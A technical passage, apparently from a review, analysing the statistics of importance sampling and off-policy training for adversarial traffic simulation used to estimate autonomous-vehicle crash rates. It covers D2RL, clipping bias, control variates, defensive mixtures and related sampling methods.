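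To estimate $J$ within 10% for the drifted policy, on-policy training needs 100 million episodes and the fixed behaviour policy needs about 10,000. For the ideal policy, on-policy training needs one episode and the fixed policy needs about 5,100, or 163,500 if type 2 takes two manoeuvres. The fixed policy is never very good in this example, but a batch of practical size is large enough for an $M$ of 52 or 100, though not for an $M$ of a million.

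Training follows the gradient of $J$, though, and the best data for estimating the gradient differ slightly from the best data for estimating $J$. Papini and colleagues prove that the variance of a policy gradient is smallest when each episode is sampled with probability proportional to its probability under the target policy times the length of its gradient vector. Applied to D2RL, their result multiplies the formula of Theorem 2 by the length of $\nabla_\theta\log q_\pi(x)$. In the two-crash example, let a single parameter control how the ideal policy divides its episodes between the two types. The best mix for estimating the gradient is then 50 to 50, instead of 60 to 40. On-policy data have only 4% more variance than this best mix, and the fixed policy's data have 48 times as much variance as on-policy data. This factor is close to the 52 in the table, so $M$ is a reasonable guide here.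 However, at the optimum, on-policy data give an exact estimate of $J$ but still a noisy estimate of its gradient.

On-policy data may also have a smaller advantage at the end of training in practice, because that advantage depends on a target policy that causes a crash in nearly every episode. Episodes without a crash contribute zero to the signal, so $M$ is at least one over the share of episodes with a crash. The trained agent in the basic D2RL experiment had crashes in 0.32% of its tests, so even its own data would have an $M$ of at least 310. A behaviour policy that caused a crash in one episode in 1,000 would have an $M$ of at least 1,000. The ratio between these two bounds is about 3 to 1, much smaller than 52 to 1. Both numbers are only lower bounds, though, and the article doesn't report the variance of the training signal under either scheme.

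### How the cost grows with the number of critical steps

Mismatches between the two policies multiply over an episode, just as they do in the test weights. Goodall and colleagues describe the result as a variance explosion, a familiar problem for off-policy learning with importance weights. For D2RL it is possible to calculate how fast the variance grows. Suppose the ideal policy makes the dangerous manoeuvre with probability $\varepsilon^*$ at each critical step, independently of what happened before, and the behaviour policy does so with probability $\varepsilon_b$. Each critical step then multiplies $M$ at the optimum by

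$$\frac{(\varepsilon^*)^2}{\varepsilon_b}+\frac{(1-\varepsilon^*)^2}{1-\varepsilon_b}.$$

With $\varepsilon_b=0.01$ and $\varepsilon^*=0.1$, the factor is 1.82 per critical step. A typical 400-metre training episode that contains any critical steps has about seven, and after seven $M$ is 66. With $\varepsilon^*=0.5$, the factor is 25, and $M$ is 6.5 billion after seven steps.

The larger number applies to crashes that take three or four dangerous manoeuvres on average, which the fixed policy would practically never produce. Few crashes should need that many. The variance depends far more on how many dangerous manoeuvres a crash requires than on how many critical moments the episode contains. Each required manoeuvre multiplies the variance by up to 100, whereas a critical moment at which the vehicle drives normally increases it by about 1%.

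Restricting control to critical states, as Feng and colleagues already did in 2021, keeps these products short. A 25-kilometre trip at 30 metres per second has about 8,300 steps of a tenth of a second. D2RL skipped 99.76% of the steps at that distance, which leaves around 20 critical ones. If the behaviour policy gives a dangerous manoeuvre a 1% probability at each critical step, and the vehicles drive normally at all 20, the trip's weight is 1.22. If the policy did the same at all 8,300 steps, the weight of an uneventful trip would have 37 digits.

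Discarding episodes without critical states also lowers the relative second moment, because these episodes have a reward of zero. If training keeps a share $\kappa$ of all episodes, the relative second moment per remaining episode falls from $M$ to $\kappa M$. In the 400-metre setting with two lanes, D2RL kept 4.3% of the episodes, which would reduce an $M$ of 52 to 2.2. The simulator still has to run each episode before it can be discarded, so this saves training data but no simulation time. At 25 kilometres, D2RL kept 91% of the episodes, so the benefit almost disappears.

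Deleting uncritical steps from a crash episode, by contrast, leaves the episode's reward unchanged, because those steps contribute a factor of 1 to both weights. The deletion removes noise from the gradient estimate, which is the subject of Theorem 1, but it does not remove the spread in $Y$ caused by the behaviour policy. A crash that the behaviour policy produces once in 10,000 episodes is just as rare after the deletion.

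### Choosing the behaviour policy's ε

The D2RL article gives no comparison to support the claim that an $\varepsilon_b$ of 0.05 or 0.1 would also work. The closest evidence it offers is that training with the small constant worked in all seven highway settings, where it was 1,500 to 2,300 times faster than plain simulation for distances up to 4 kilometres and 940 times faster at 25 kilometres. These results suggest that one constant can work for several road layouts and distances, but they don't show the effect of changing it.

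The table below uses the formulas above to estimate roughly how much this should matter when the target policy is ideal. Each episode offers one opportunity for each type of crash, and the dangerous manoeuvre or pair of manoeuvres always causes that crash. These simplifications isolate the effect of $\varepsilon_b$. The last two columns show the weight of a crash that occurs although the selected vehicle drives normally at every critical step, for 7 critical steps (a short test) and 22 (a 25-kilometre trip). These are the approximate average numbers of critical steps in the episodes that D2RL keeps.

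| $\varepsilon_b$ | $M$, one manoeuvre per crash | $M$, type 2 needs two manoeuvres | Largest weight after 7 ordinary manoeuvres | Largest weight after 22 ordinary manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52 | 1,636 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 71 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 20 | 2.1 | 10 |

The claim is plausible for crashes that take one dangerous manoeuvre. A batch of 10,000 episodes would estimate $J$ with an error of 7% at $\varepsilon_b=0.01$ and 2% at 0.1, and either is probably accurate enough to train on. For crashes that take two manoeuvres, the errors are 40% and 4%. At 0.01, the average batch contains one type 2 crash, and 37% of batches contain none. At 0.1, the average batch contains 100.

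By this arithmetic, a value above 0.01 is therefore better, at least for short tests. On long trips, however, a larger value makes crashes that follow ordinary manoeuvres rarer in the data than in natural traffic. It also increases reliance on the surrogate model, because the behaviour policy spends more of its episodes on manoeuvres that the model rates as dangerous. Feng and colleagues present a small value as a balance between exploring natural traffic and exploiting the criticality measure. Training agents at 0.01 and 0.1 and counting their crashes by the number of dangerous manoeuvres would show where that balance lies.

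### What clipping gives up

Off-policy algorithms often limit the variance by capping large weights. Goodall and colleagues review several that cap the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, which keeps updates stable but introduces some bias. In one common design, the cap also causes the value estimates to settle between the true values for the target policy and those for the behaviour policy.

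D2RL clips the whole reward instead of the individual ratios, which also reduces variance but adds bias. With the same ideal target policy, consider a type 2 crash that needs two manoeuvres, with $\varepsilon_b=0.01$. If the reward is scaled so that the penalty for a type 1 crash is 10, the penalty for a type 2 crash would be 667, which clipping cuts to 100. The relative second moment falls from 1,636 to 165, but the average penalty becomes 34% too low, and collecting more episodes doesn't correct it.

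This bias understates the effect on training. At the same scale, the unclipped penalty for a type 2 crash is $267/q_\pi$, where $q_\pi$ is the target policy's probability of producing it. Since $q_\pi$ can't exceed 1, the penalty is always above the limit of 100, so the agent can never lower its average penalty by producing type 2 crashes more often. It can still do so by producing more type 1 crashes. If the two types compete for the same episodes, the best policy under the clipped reward produces only type 1.

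If the scale is ten times smaller, the type 2 penalty drops below the limit once the target policy produces that crash in more than 27% of episodes. An untrained policy is unlikely to crash that way so often. Increasing $\varepsilon_b$ is more effective because it lowers the penalty itself. At $\varepsilon_b=0.1$, the behaviour policy produces the two-manoeuvre crash 100 times as often, and its weight $W_b$ falls by the same factor.

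### Reducing the variance of the final estimate

A noisy training signal can leave the target policy far from the ideal. The 91,000 tests that the trained agent needed in the basic experiment correspond to a test variance of about 3,000 times $\mu^2$. Control variates can reduce this kind of variance after the tests, without further training.

A control variate is a quantity that correlates with the test result and whose average is known in advance. Subtracting a suitable multiple of its deviation from that average removes the variation it shares with the test result. If their correlation is $r$, the best multiple reduces the variance to $1-r^2$ times its original value.

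Such a quantity is hard to find for a black-box car. Yang and colleagues (2022) obtain one by testing with a mixture of several importance distributions $q_1,\dots,q_m$, each built from a different surrogate model. Under the mixture $q_{\text{mix}}$, the ratio $q_j(x)/q_{\text{mix}}(x)$ has an average of exactly 1 however the car behaves, because the mixture's probabilities cancel and those of $q_j$ add up to 1.

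The two-crash example shows why this works. If half the tests use the ideal policy and half use the fixed behaviour policy, type 1 crashes occur in 30.5% of tests and type 2 crashes in 20.5%.

| Result of the test | Probability | Weighted result | $q_1/q_{\text{mix}}$ for the ideal policy | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 crash | 0.305 | 0.0000197 | 1.97 | 0.00001 |
| Type 2 crash | 0.205 | 0.0000195 | 1.95 | 0.00001 |
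| No crash | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.00001 |

The correction subtracts $0.00001\times(q_1/q_{\text{mix}}-1)$ from each weighted result. Every test then gives the exact crash rate, even one without a crash. In practice, none of the distributions is ideal and nobody knows the best multiples, so a linear regression of the weighted results on the ratios estimates them. With the best multiples, the variance is at most what any one component would give if it were used alone for only its share of the tests. A few poor surrogate models therefore increase the variance only by a limited amount, as long as one model is good.

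Long episodes cause trouble for the control variates, as they do for the weights. If the mixture chooses among ten distributions at every step of a ten-second episode with ten steps per second, there are $10^{100}$ possible combinations, and each is a separate control variate. Yang and colleagues reduce the number by using only the critical steps, which is why they call their control variates sparse. They group the tests by the number of critical steps, run a separate regression for each group and add up the results. With three surrogate models and six critical steps, there are $3^6=729$ combinations.

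The method was tested on an overtaking manoeuvre in which a background vehicle follows another car in the left lane and may cut in ahead of the car under test, which is approaching in the right lane. Each episode lasts up to 20 seconds and takes more than 1,400 variables to describe fully. Plain simulation needed 121 million tests to reach a relative half-width of 0.3, and the 2021 adversarial environment with three surrogate models needed 6.76 million. Control variates lowered this to 592,000 without noticeably changing the estimated crash rate.

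That reduction by a factor of 11 comes from a single series. When the researchers reshuffled the test results 200 times, the average factor for the same car was 6.8. Across twelve versions of the car's driving model, the factor averaged about 10 and ranged from 6.8 to 13.4. The gain was smallest when the car matched one of the surrogate models exactly, because any mismatch hurt the uncorrected tests more than the corrected ones.

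Part of the gain makes up for efficiency lost by using the mixture. In this experiment the adversarial environment was only 18 times faster than plain simulation, which Yang and colleagues attribute to combining surrogate models, a choice that makes the tests more robust but less efficient. The guaranteed upper limit on the variance also rises with the number of critical steps, because it equals the variance of the best combination divided by the product of that combination's shares at each step. With three surrogate models in equal shares and six critical steps, the limit is 729 times the variance of the best combination.

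The corrected estimate is unbiased if the multiples don't depend on the test results. Fitting them to the same results introduces a small bias, which Yang and colleagues consider negligible. The experiment used the hand-built environment of 2021, so it doesn't show how much control variates would help with a D2RL agent. Using them with that agent would require testing with at least one more importance distribution, because with a single distribution the ratio is always 1 and can't reduce the variance.

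## Behaviour policies that adapt during training

Fixed data are better while the target policy doesn't cover all crashes, and on-policy data are better once it does. Both conditions can occur in one training run, and engineers can't tell from the data when the change happens. A behaviour policy that partly follows the target policy could work in both conditions.

### Mixing in a share of fixed data

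The simplest compromise is a defensive mixture. Most training episodes come from the current target policy, and a constant share $\alpha$ comes from a safe policy with distribution $q_0$, for which D2RL's fixed behaviour policy is the obvious candidate:

$$q_b(x)=(1-\alpha)\,q_\pi(x)+\alpha\,q_0(x).$$

One policy drives each episode from start to finish. Because $q_b$ is never smaller than either of the two terms, the relative second moment of the training signal has a simple upper limit:

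$$M\le\min\left(\frac{M_\pi}{1-\alpha},\ \frac{M_0}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $M_\pi$ is the value for purely on-policy data and $M_0$ the value for purely fixed data. With a 10% share, $M$ is at most 1.11 times the on-policy value and at most ten times the fixed one. The table shows $M$ for several shares in the two-crash example. In the last column, a type 2 crash needs two dangerous manoeuvres, so the fixed policy produces it in one episode in 10,000.

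| Share of fixed data | Drifted target policy | Ideal target policy | Drifted, type 2 needs two manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (on-policy) | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 1.01 | 500,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.11 | 92,000 |
| 50% | 200 | 1.96 | 20,000 |
| 100% (fixed policy) | 100 | 52 | 10,000 |

Drawing 10% of episodes from the fixed policy protects against the worst effects of drift, with little loss of precision when training goes well. For the drifted policy, this mixture is ten times worse than the fixed policy alone but a thousand times better than on-policy data. A batch of 10,000 episodes then contains about ten type 2 crashes, and only about one batch in 20,000 contains none. For the ideal policy, the mixture adds 11% to the on-policy value, while switching entirely to the fixed policy would multiply it by 52.

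However, the fixed episodes can only supply crashes that the fixed policy produces. If a type 2 crash takes two manoeuvres, only about one batch in ten will contain one among its 1,000 fixed episodes, and the loop of missing data can start again.

The benefit also depends on calculating each episode's weight $W_b$ from the mixture's probability, whichever policy drove the episode. If each weight used the probability under the episode's own policy instead, a type 2 crash from the drifted policy would have $W_b = 4$, and $M$ would be about 900,000. With the mixture's probability, the same crash has $W_b = 0.004$, and $M$ is 1,000. The survey *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) identifies the mixture weighting as the one with the lowest variance. It also recommends taking a fixed number of samples from each component, here 9,000 and 1,000 episodes, instead of choosing the policy at random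 for each episode.

The idea is older than reinforcement learning for traffic. In *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, Hesterberg (1995) limited the importance weights by adding the original distribution, here natural traffic, to the sampling distribution. According to *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014), a natural share of $\alpha$ keeps every weight at or below $1/\alpha$, but the variance can still be much larger than that of the best component. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out that the guaranteed limit on the variance is lowest at $\alpha=1$, which is plain simulation, so minimising that limit removes the benefit of importance sampling.

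Natural traffic would be a poor safe component for training, because the safe component has to produce the neglected crashes and natural traffic hardly ever crashes. A 10% share of natural traffic keeps every $W_b$ at or below 10, but $M$ for the drifted policy is still about 770,000.

A defensive share also weakens the agent's incentive to avoid crashes whose penalties are clipped. With the larger reward scale used earlier, about 2.8 million, a purely on-policy agent can lower the clipped penalty for type 2 crashes from 0.067 to zero by no longer causing them. With a 10% fixed share, it can lower the penalty only from 0.13 to 0.10, because the fixed episodes keep producing type 2 crashes.

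Testers could use the same mixture in the crash-rate tests. If the fixed policy drives 10% of the tests, the drifted agent needs about 4,800 instead of 4.8 million to reach a relative half-width of 0.3, based on its true variance. The stopping rule would still be unsafe, because a series without a type 2 crash reaches the threshold after about 80 tests, and 92% of series of that length contain no such crash. Testers would therefore also need to set a minimum number of tests.

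Unlike a fixed policy, the mixture needs new simulations after each update, because most of its data come from the changing target policy. It also needs both policies' probabilities for every recorded manoeuvre. Feng and colleagues compared only the two pure schemes, so these figures for traffic are calculated rather than measured.

### Fitting the behaviour policy to the gradient

A mixture doesn't look for the best behaviour policy. Papini and colleagues try to learn it alongside the target policy. Since generally no policy can produce the ideal distribution for estimating the gradient, their algorithm looks for the policy that comes closest to it, and repeats four steps:

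1. Run a set of episodes with the current target policy.
2. Fit a behaviour policy to these episodes, giving each one a weight equal to the length of its gradient vector.
3. Collect new episodes, a share $\alpha$ with the target policy and the rest with the fitted behaviour policy.
4. Estimate the gradient from the new episodes with importance weights, and update the target policy.

The second step is a weighted cross-entropy minimization. It chooses the behaviour policy's parameters $\phi$ to minimize

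$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi}\left[-\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\log q_\phi(x)\right],$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient estimate from one episode. This amounts to imitating the recorded actions, with more attention to episodes that would change the target policy a lot. The fit needs only the policy's action probabilities, so it works for a black-box car.

How much a fitted policy reduces the variance depends on its chi-square divergence from the ideal distribution, which measures the average squared mismatch between the two. This divergence is hard to minimize from data, and a few episodes that the fitted policy almost never produces can make it very large. The defensive share, which is the part of the data that comes from the target policy, limits the importance weights. The fitted policy then only needs a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal distribution, and the cross-entropy step minimizes that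 divergence.

Theorem 2 of the paper gives the share as a function of the remaining divergence $D$:

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{D}{2-D}}.$$

The required share of on-policy data rises as the fit worsens. It is 10% at a divergence of 0.02 and 58% at a divergence of 0.5. At a divergence of 1 it is 100%, which is ordinary on-policy training.

Even with a nearly perfect fit, the theorem guarantees lower variance only if the average squared gradient length is more than ten times the square of the average length. This holds if fewer than one episode in ten contributes to the gradient. Crash data meet that condition, since the trained D2RL agent crashed in only 0.32% of its tests. An ideal agent that crashed in every episode might not meet it, but its on-policy gradient would already be good.

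According to the convergence result, the number of episodes needed to reduce the average gradient length to a small value $\delta$, where training has nearly levelled off, grows as $\delta^{-4}$. This is the same rate as for REINFORCE, and it means that halving $\delta$ takes 16 times as many episodes. The improvement over REINFORCE is a smaller constant, which depends on the variance left after fitting the behaviour policy. If that variance is negligible, the rate improves to $\delta^{-10/3}$, and halving $\delta$ takes about ten times as many episodes.

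The proof covers linear Gaussian and softmax policies and similar families, but not deep networks like D2RL's. It also assumes that some policy in the family reproduces the ideal distribution exactly, which Papini and colleagues call impossible in most practical cases. Their upper bound on the fitting error grows with the cube of the episode's length. If this carried over to traffic, dense training would shrink that factor nearly 7,000-fold by cutting an episode from 133 steps to seven critical ones.

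Their experiments use small control problems. In a linear control task with two time steps and a one-dimensional state, they compared the gradient variance of the two schemes at equal budgets of 100 episodes, with 100 repetitions per setting. The largest reported reduction was 4.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.02 to 6.07. The main tables list only the settings with the largest reductions, and some of their confidence intervals still include zero. The size of the defensive share had no clear effect. Most of the best results also reused the episodes from the fitting step to estimate the gradient, which biases the estimate.

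In Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the method learned faster than STORM-PG, an established variance-reduction algorithm, at all five batch sizes tested, from 5 to 100 episodes. These runs set the defensive share to zero, so they are evidence for learning a behaviour policy but don't test the safeguard that the theory relies on.

The fitting step would be a weak point for a drifted traffic agent. If 5,000 episodes come from the drifted target policy, the chance that they include a type 2 crash is 0.5%. Without one, the fitted policy imitates only type 1 crashes. The defensive share doesn't help, because it comes from the target policy too. The algorithm would need some data from a policy that covers the neglected crashes, and its formulas can combine episodes from several policies. It also has to fit a second policy in each round and compute the gradient length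 of every episode, which a fixed policy doesn't require. Papini and colleagues did not test the algorithm on traffic.

### Behaviour Policy Optimization

Behaviour Policy Optimization, which Goodall and colleagues published in November 2025, reduces the variance of the return instead of the gradient. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, and algorithms such as PPO use estimates of it to judge actions. The method chooses the best action probabilities for one step at a time, on the assumption that the target policy takes over afterwards. In state $s$, the behaviour policy should choose action $u$ with probability

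$$\mu(u\mid s)\propto\pi(u\mid s)\sqrt{\hat q(s,u)},$$

where $\hat q(s,u)$ is the average squared return after that action under the target policy.

Suppose the target policy chooses with equal probability between an action that always returns 1 and one that always returns 3. The average return is 2. The square roots of the mean squared returns are 1 and 3, so the behaviour policy takes the first action 25% of the time and the second 75%. After correction, the first action counts as $1\times0.5/0.25=2$ and the second as $3\times0.5/0.75=2$. Every corrected sample equals the average, whereas on-policy samples are either 1 or 3.

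Goodall and colleagues prove that this policy's return estimates are unbiased and never have more variance than on-policy estimates, with strictly less variance unless all actions have the same average squared return. The proof requires the exact value of $\hat q$ and uncapped importance weights, so it doesn't cover the implementation they ran. That implementation caps the weights, estimates the average return and the average squared return with two additional neural networks, and learns the behaviour policy with a third.

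The experiments measured the method's benefit in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent learns to move a simulated body. The table compares ordinary PPO with PPO plus the new behaviour policy, averaged over ten runs. The third column uses the same caps on the weights in every task, and the last column shows the best result from four ways of capping them.

| Task | PPO | With learned behaviour policy, same caps | Change | Best of four caps |
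|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,106 | 1,690 | +53% | 1,690 |
| HalfCheetah, state-dependent exploration | 3,425 | 3,431 | 0% | 3,742 |
| HalfCheetah, default settings | 3,527 | 4,749 | +35% | 4,749 |
| Hopper | 2,126 | 2,316 | +9% | 2,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,091 | 2,898 | +39% | 3,044 |

The new method scored higher than PPO in 19 of the 20 combinations of task and cap. The averages are uncertain, since the error margins on HalfCheetah with default settings are 670 for PPO and 419 for the new method. The best cap also differed between tasks. These scores measure how well the agent performed after training, so they are only indirect evidence of the variance reduction.

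The method also suits PPO better than a fixed behaviour policy does, because its behaviour policy follows the target policy, which usually keeps the probability ratios between the two moderate.

Goodall and colleagues did not test their method on traffic, where rare crashes would be harder to handle than their tasks, in which every episode gives some reward. The behaviour policy starts as a copy of the target policy, so if the target had drifted, the behaviour policy would produce type 2 crashes just as rarely. The network for squared returns would then have no such crashes to learn from. If it predicted zero for the manoeuvres that lead to them, the formula would give those manoeuvres zero probability. A traffic version would need a defensive share from another policy, in addition to the three extra networks.

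### Penalizing missed failures and remembering rare ones

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (December 2024) change the training objective itself. Their method, in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trains a sampler to imitate the distribution of failures, which is the ideal distribution $q^*$. It minimizes the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence,

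$$D(q^*\,\|\,q)=\sum_x q^*(x)\log\frac{q^*(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The forward divergence, $D(q^*\,\|\,q)$, grows when the sampler undersamples some failures. The reverse divergence, $D(q\,\|\,q^*)$, averages over what the sampler produces, so a missing failure adds little to it. For the drifted policy's crashes in the two-crash example, the forward divergence is 4.4 and the reverse divergence is 0.5. If the policy stopped producing type 2 crashes, the forward divergence would become infinite and the reverse divergence would stay at 0.5.

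Like the forward divergence, D2RL's objective $J$ penalizes missed crashes, but far more steeply. If a type 2 crash becomes 1,000 times rarer, its contribution to $J$ grows 1,000 times, while the forward divergence rises by only 2.8. D2RL needs clipping because its rewards differ by factors of a million. The logarithm in the forward divergence avoids this, and the two objectives have the same ideal solution.

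To get round the chicken-and-egg problem of needing failures to learn from, Delecki and colleagues use Markov chain sampling, which keeps a set of episodes and updates it gradually. In each round, the current sampler proposes a new episode for every stored one. With $w$ as the weight of the stored episode and $w'$ as that of the new one, the new episode takes its place with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{w'}{w}\right).$$

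The sampler then learns to imitate the stored set, and the next round begins.

This rule keeps rare failures in the training set. Suppose the stored set contains a type 2 crash with weight 4, and the drifted policy proposes a type 1 crash with weight 0.00002. The replacement happens with probability 0.000005, so the type 2 crash stays for a very long time. Ordinary on-policy training would discard it after one batch. The sampler still has to find the crash once. To make this easier, the method replaces the sharp boundary between failure and safety with a smooth curve, so episodes that come close to failure also count a little. Training starts from a sampler that matches natural conditions.

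The sampler is a neural network that reads the system's state at each step and outputs a normal distribution over disturbances, such as a push or a sensor error. Delecki and colleagues tested it on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 episodes each. The table lists the average size of the error relative to the failure rate.

| System | Steps | Failure rate | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy method | Policy gradient | State-dependent sampler |
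|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 20 | $1.96\times10^{-5}$ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 100 | $5.90\times10^{-5}$ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | $2.23\times10^{-5}$ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | $6.59\times10^{-5}$ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The new sampler had the smallest error on every system, though its lead over the cross-entropy method was modest for aircraft collision avoidance. Its average signed error was between −5% and +6%. The reference rates come from ten million plain simulations, which produced only about 200 failures for the pendulum. The pendulum's reference rate therefore has a standard error of 7%, so the remaining errors are too small to interpret.

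Results from the older methods are some of the clearest evidence that learned samplers underestimate failure rates. The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimate was 54% too low on average, close to the 50% expected from missing one of two equally likely failures. The policy-gradient method, which trains its sampler with reinforcement learning, gave estimates that were too low on average for all four systems, including 91% too low for both aircraft systems. Delecki and colleagues attribute its errors to high variance and a poor fit to the failure distribution, which is a broader explanation than missing one kind of failure.

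The crosswalk is the only road test. The sampler controls a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The car brakes according to a standard car-following formula. There are no background vehicles, so the experiment doesn't show how well the sampler would work on a busy highway. Unlike a fixed behaviour policy, the method needs a continuous measure of how close each episode came to a failure, a stored set of episodes and repeated training of the sampler.

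### Defensive mixtures in recent robot and traffic tests

A July 2026 paper applies a defensive mixture to robots. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, train a network to score how likely each test scenario is to make a robot fail. If there are $m$ possible scenarios, the sampler chooses scenario $i$ with probability

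$$q(i)=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\kappa_i}{\sum_j\kappa_j}+\frac{\alpha}{m},$$

where $\kappa_i$ depends on the predicted risk. The second term keeps the weighted failure rate unbiased, as the natural draws do in the 2021 traffic design. The sampler adapts because the researchers retrain the network on new outcomes after each round of robot training. The role of the data differs from D2RL's, since this training improves the system under test and not an adversary.

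For Go2, a four-legged robot, the sampler chose among 10,000 terrain shapes at each step of a simulated walk, with $\alpha = 0.01$. Based on about 120,000 weighted test walks per configuration, the estimated failure rate fell from $3.58\times10^{-4}$ before training to $1.47\times10^{-4}$ after six rounds and a final adjustment. With ordinary conditions spread evenly over the terrain shapes, a 1% share limits the weight to 100 per step, but three such steps could still multiply the cumulative weight by a million. The program therefore monitors the cumulative weight and returns to uniform sampling when necessary.

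He and colleagues tested a physical robot arm that had to pick up a banana and place it on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11.15% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.72% for the final one (1.3% to 6.6%). The weights were so uneven that the trials were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones. The intervals reflect only the trials that took place. If the uniform part supplied 1% of trials here too, 50 trials would include an average of half a trial from it, too few to reveal a failure that the risk network had missed.

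He and colleagues also illustrate the drawback of concentrating on dangerous cases when the amount of data is fixed. They trained a small classifier on each of two sets of 110 examples, ten critical and 100 ordinary. The first set drew its critical examples from ten different regions and its ordinary ones from a single region, and the second did the reverse. On the nine critical regions that only the first set covered, accuracy was 77% with the first set and 45% with the second. On ordinary cases, it was 71% with the first set and 92% with the second. Reweighting can't make up for regions missing from a set, because it only changes how much the recorded scenarios count.

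This work extends a 2026 driving method by Feng and colleagues. According to He and colleagues, that method derives a training distribution from the size of the gradient, much like the ideal distribution in Papini and colleagues' theorem, and trains a specialist to take over from the ordinary driving policy in risky situations. It trains the car rather than the background vehicles.

Recent methods for background vehicles are more conservative. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose a two-part test programme that independent organizations could run without access to a car's software. One half checks basic driving skills in set scenarios, and the other, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates the crash rate in the naturalistic and adversarial environment that began with the 2021 design. An earlier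 version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), keeps the 2021 sampling rule and uses a model of human driving as the surrogate for the car. Yang and colleagues go further by adapting the test traffic to the particular car under test.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, the limit on an episode's weight still grows with each altered manoeuvre. With a natural share of 10%, each one multiplies the limit by 10, so it reaches 1,000 after three. If testers also ran 10% of whole episodes in natural traffic and calculated the weights from the combined distribution, no weight could exceed 10, however many manoeuvres the episode contained.

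## Crashes that both schemes can miss, and checks that reveal them

Limiting the weights reduces the statistical damage from a missed crash, but it doesn't make that crash more frequent in the data. In D2RL, the surrogate model determines which crashes the fixed behaviour policy targets, because the policy uses the surrogate-based criticality measure to choose both the vehicle and its dangerous manoeuvre. If the real car crashes in a situation where the surrogate wouldn't, the measure can be zero there. Every vehicle then drives naturally, so the crash occurs only at its tiny natural rate in on-policy data, off-policy data and the final tests.

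### Crashes that the surrogate model doesn't have

Suppose the car in the two-crash example also has a type 3 crash of this kind, with a natural probability of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. The true crash rate is now $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Training can't make type 3 crashes more frequent, because the network sets $\varepsilon$ only at critical moments and these crashes have none. Even with a target policy that handles types 1 and 2 perfectly, 98% of series of 10,000 tests would give an estimate of $10^{-5}$, and the measured error would not show that a sixth of the crash rate is missing.

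Such crashes also limit how much time the tests can save. Each has a weight of 1, so if they make up a share $s$ of the crash rate, they add $s\mu$ to the second moment $J$. The true speed-up over plain simulation is then at most about $1/s$, or about six here. By the same calculation, D2RL's measured speed-up of about 2,100 in the basic experiment is real only if the criticality measure misses less than 0.05% of the crash rate.

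The measure can also flag a critical moment but single out the wrong manoeuvre. The behaviour policy then makes the truly dangerous manoeuvre at about 99% of its natural rate, so the data contain hardly any of the resulting crashes. A target policy with $\varepsilon = 0.999$ makes the same manoeuvre almost 1,000 times less often than human drivers do. The off-policy reward would heavily penalize making it so rare, but only after such a crash had appeared in the data.

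Feng and colleagues describe their measure as an outer approximation of the car's crash rate, so it should flag too many states rather than too few. But this safety margin depends on the surrogate model, and a surrogate that drives better than the real car can remove it.

### Several surrogates and a policy that looks for gaps

Yang and colleagues demonstrated this failure in their 2024 paper. They tested a car that followed the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following formula, in the same kind of overtaking scenario as in their control-variate experiment. They built the 2021 adversarial environment from a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car. The estimated crash rate failed to converge to the naturalistic rate, and they attribute this to crash situations that the surrogate left out. The natural draws in the 2021 design kept those crashes possible, but the tests rarely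 included them.

The environment gave the correct rate when it was built from three surrogates with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. At each critical moment, it averages the manoeuvre probabilities that the three surrogates imply. If only one surrogate predicts that a manoeuvre is dangerous, the manoeuvre keeps a third of the probability it would have with that surrogate alone, so its contribution to the weight triples at most. If the environment used a single surrogate that missed the danger, the manoeuvre could stay at its natural rate.

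Equal shares are a cautious choice that suits no car in particular. The method that Yang and colleagues propose, the adaptive testing environment (AdaTE), adjusts the shares to the car under test. It learns the table of crash probabilities described earlier, written here as $\hat C(s,u)$ for manoeuvre $u$ in state $s$. It then chooses the surrogates' shares $\alpha_j$, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, so that their combined predictions match the table:

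$$\min_{\alpha}\ \frac12\sum_{(s,u)}\left[\hat C(s,u)-C_\alpha(s,u)\right]^2,\qquad C_\alpha=\sum_j\alpha_j C_j.$$

Here $C_j$ is the crash probability that surrogate $j$ predicts, and the sum covers the critical state-manoeuvre pairs that training has visited.

An accurate table for every state would take too many tests, so the behaviour policy concentrates on places where the surrogates seem to be wrong. It measures the relative gap

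$$g(s,u)=\frac{\left|\hat C(s,u)-C_\alpha(s,u)\right|}{C_\alpha(s,u)}$$

and makes the manoeuvre with the highest value of

$$P(u\mid s)\left[g(s,u)+2\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,u)}\right],$$

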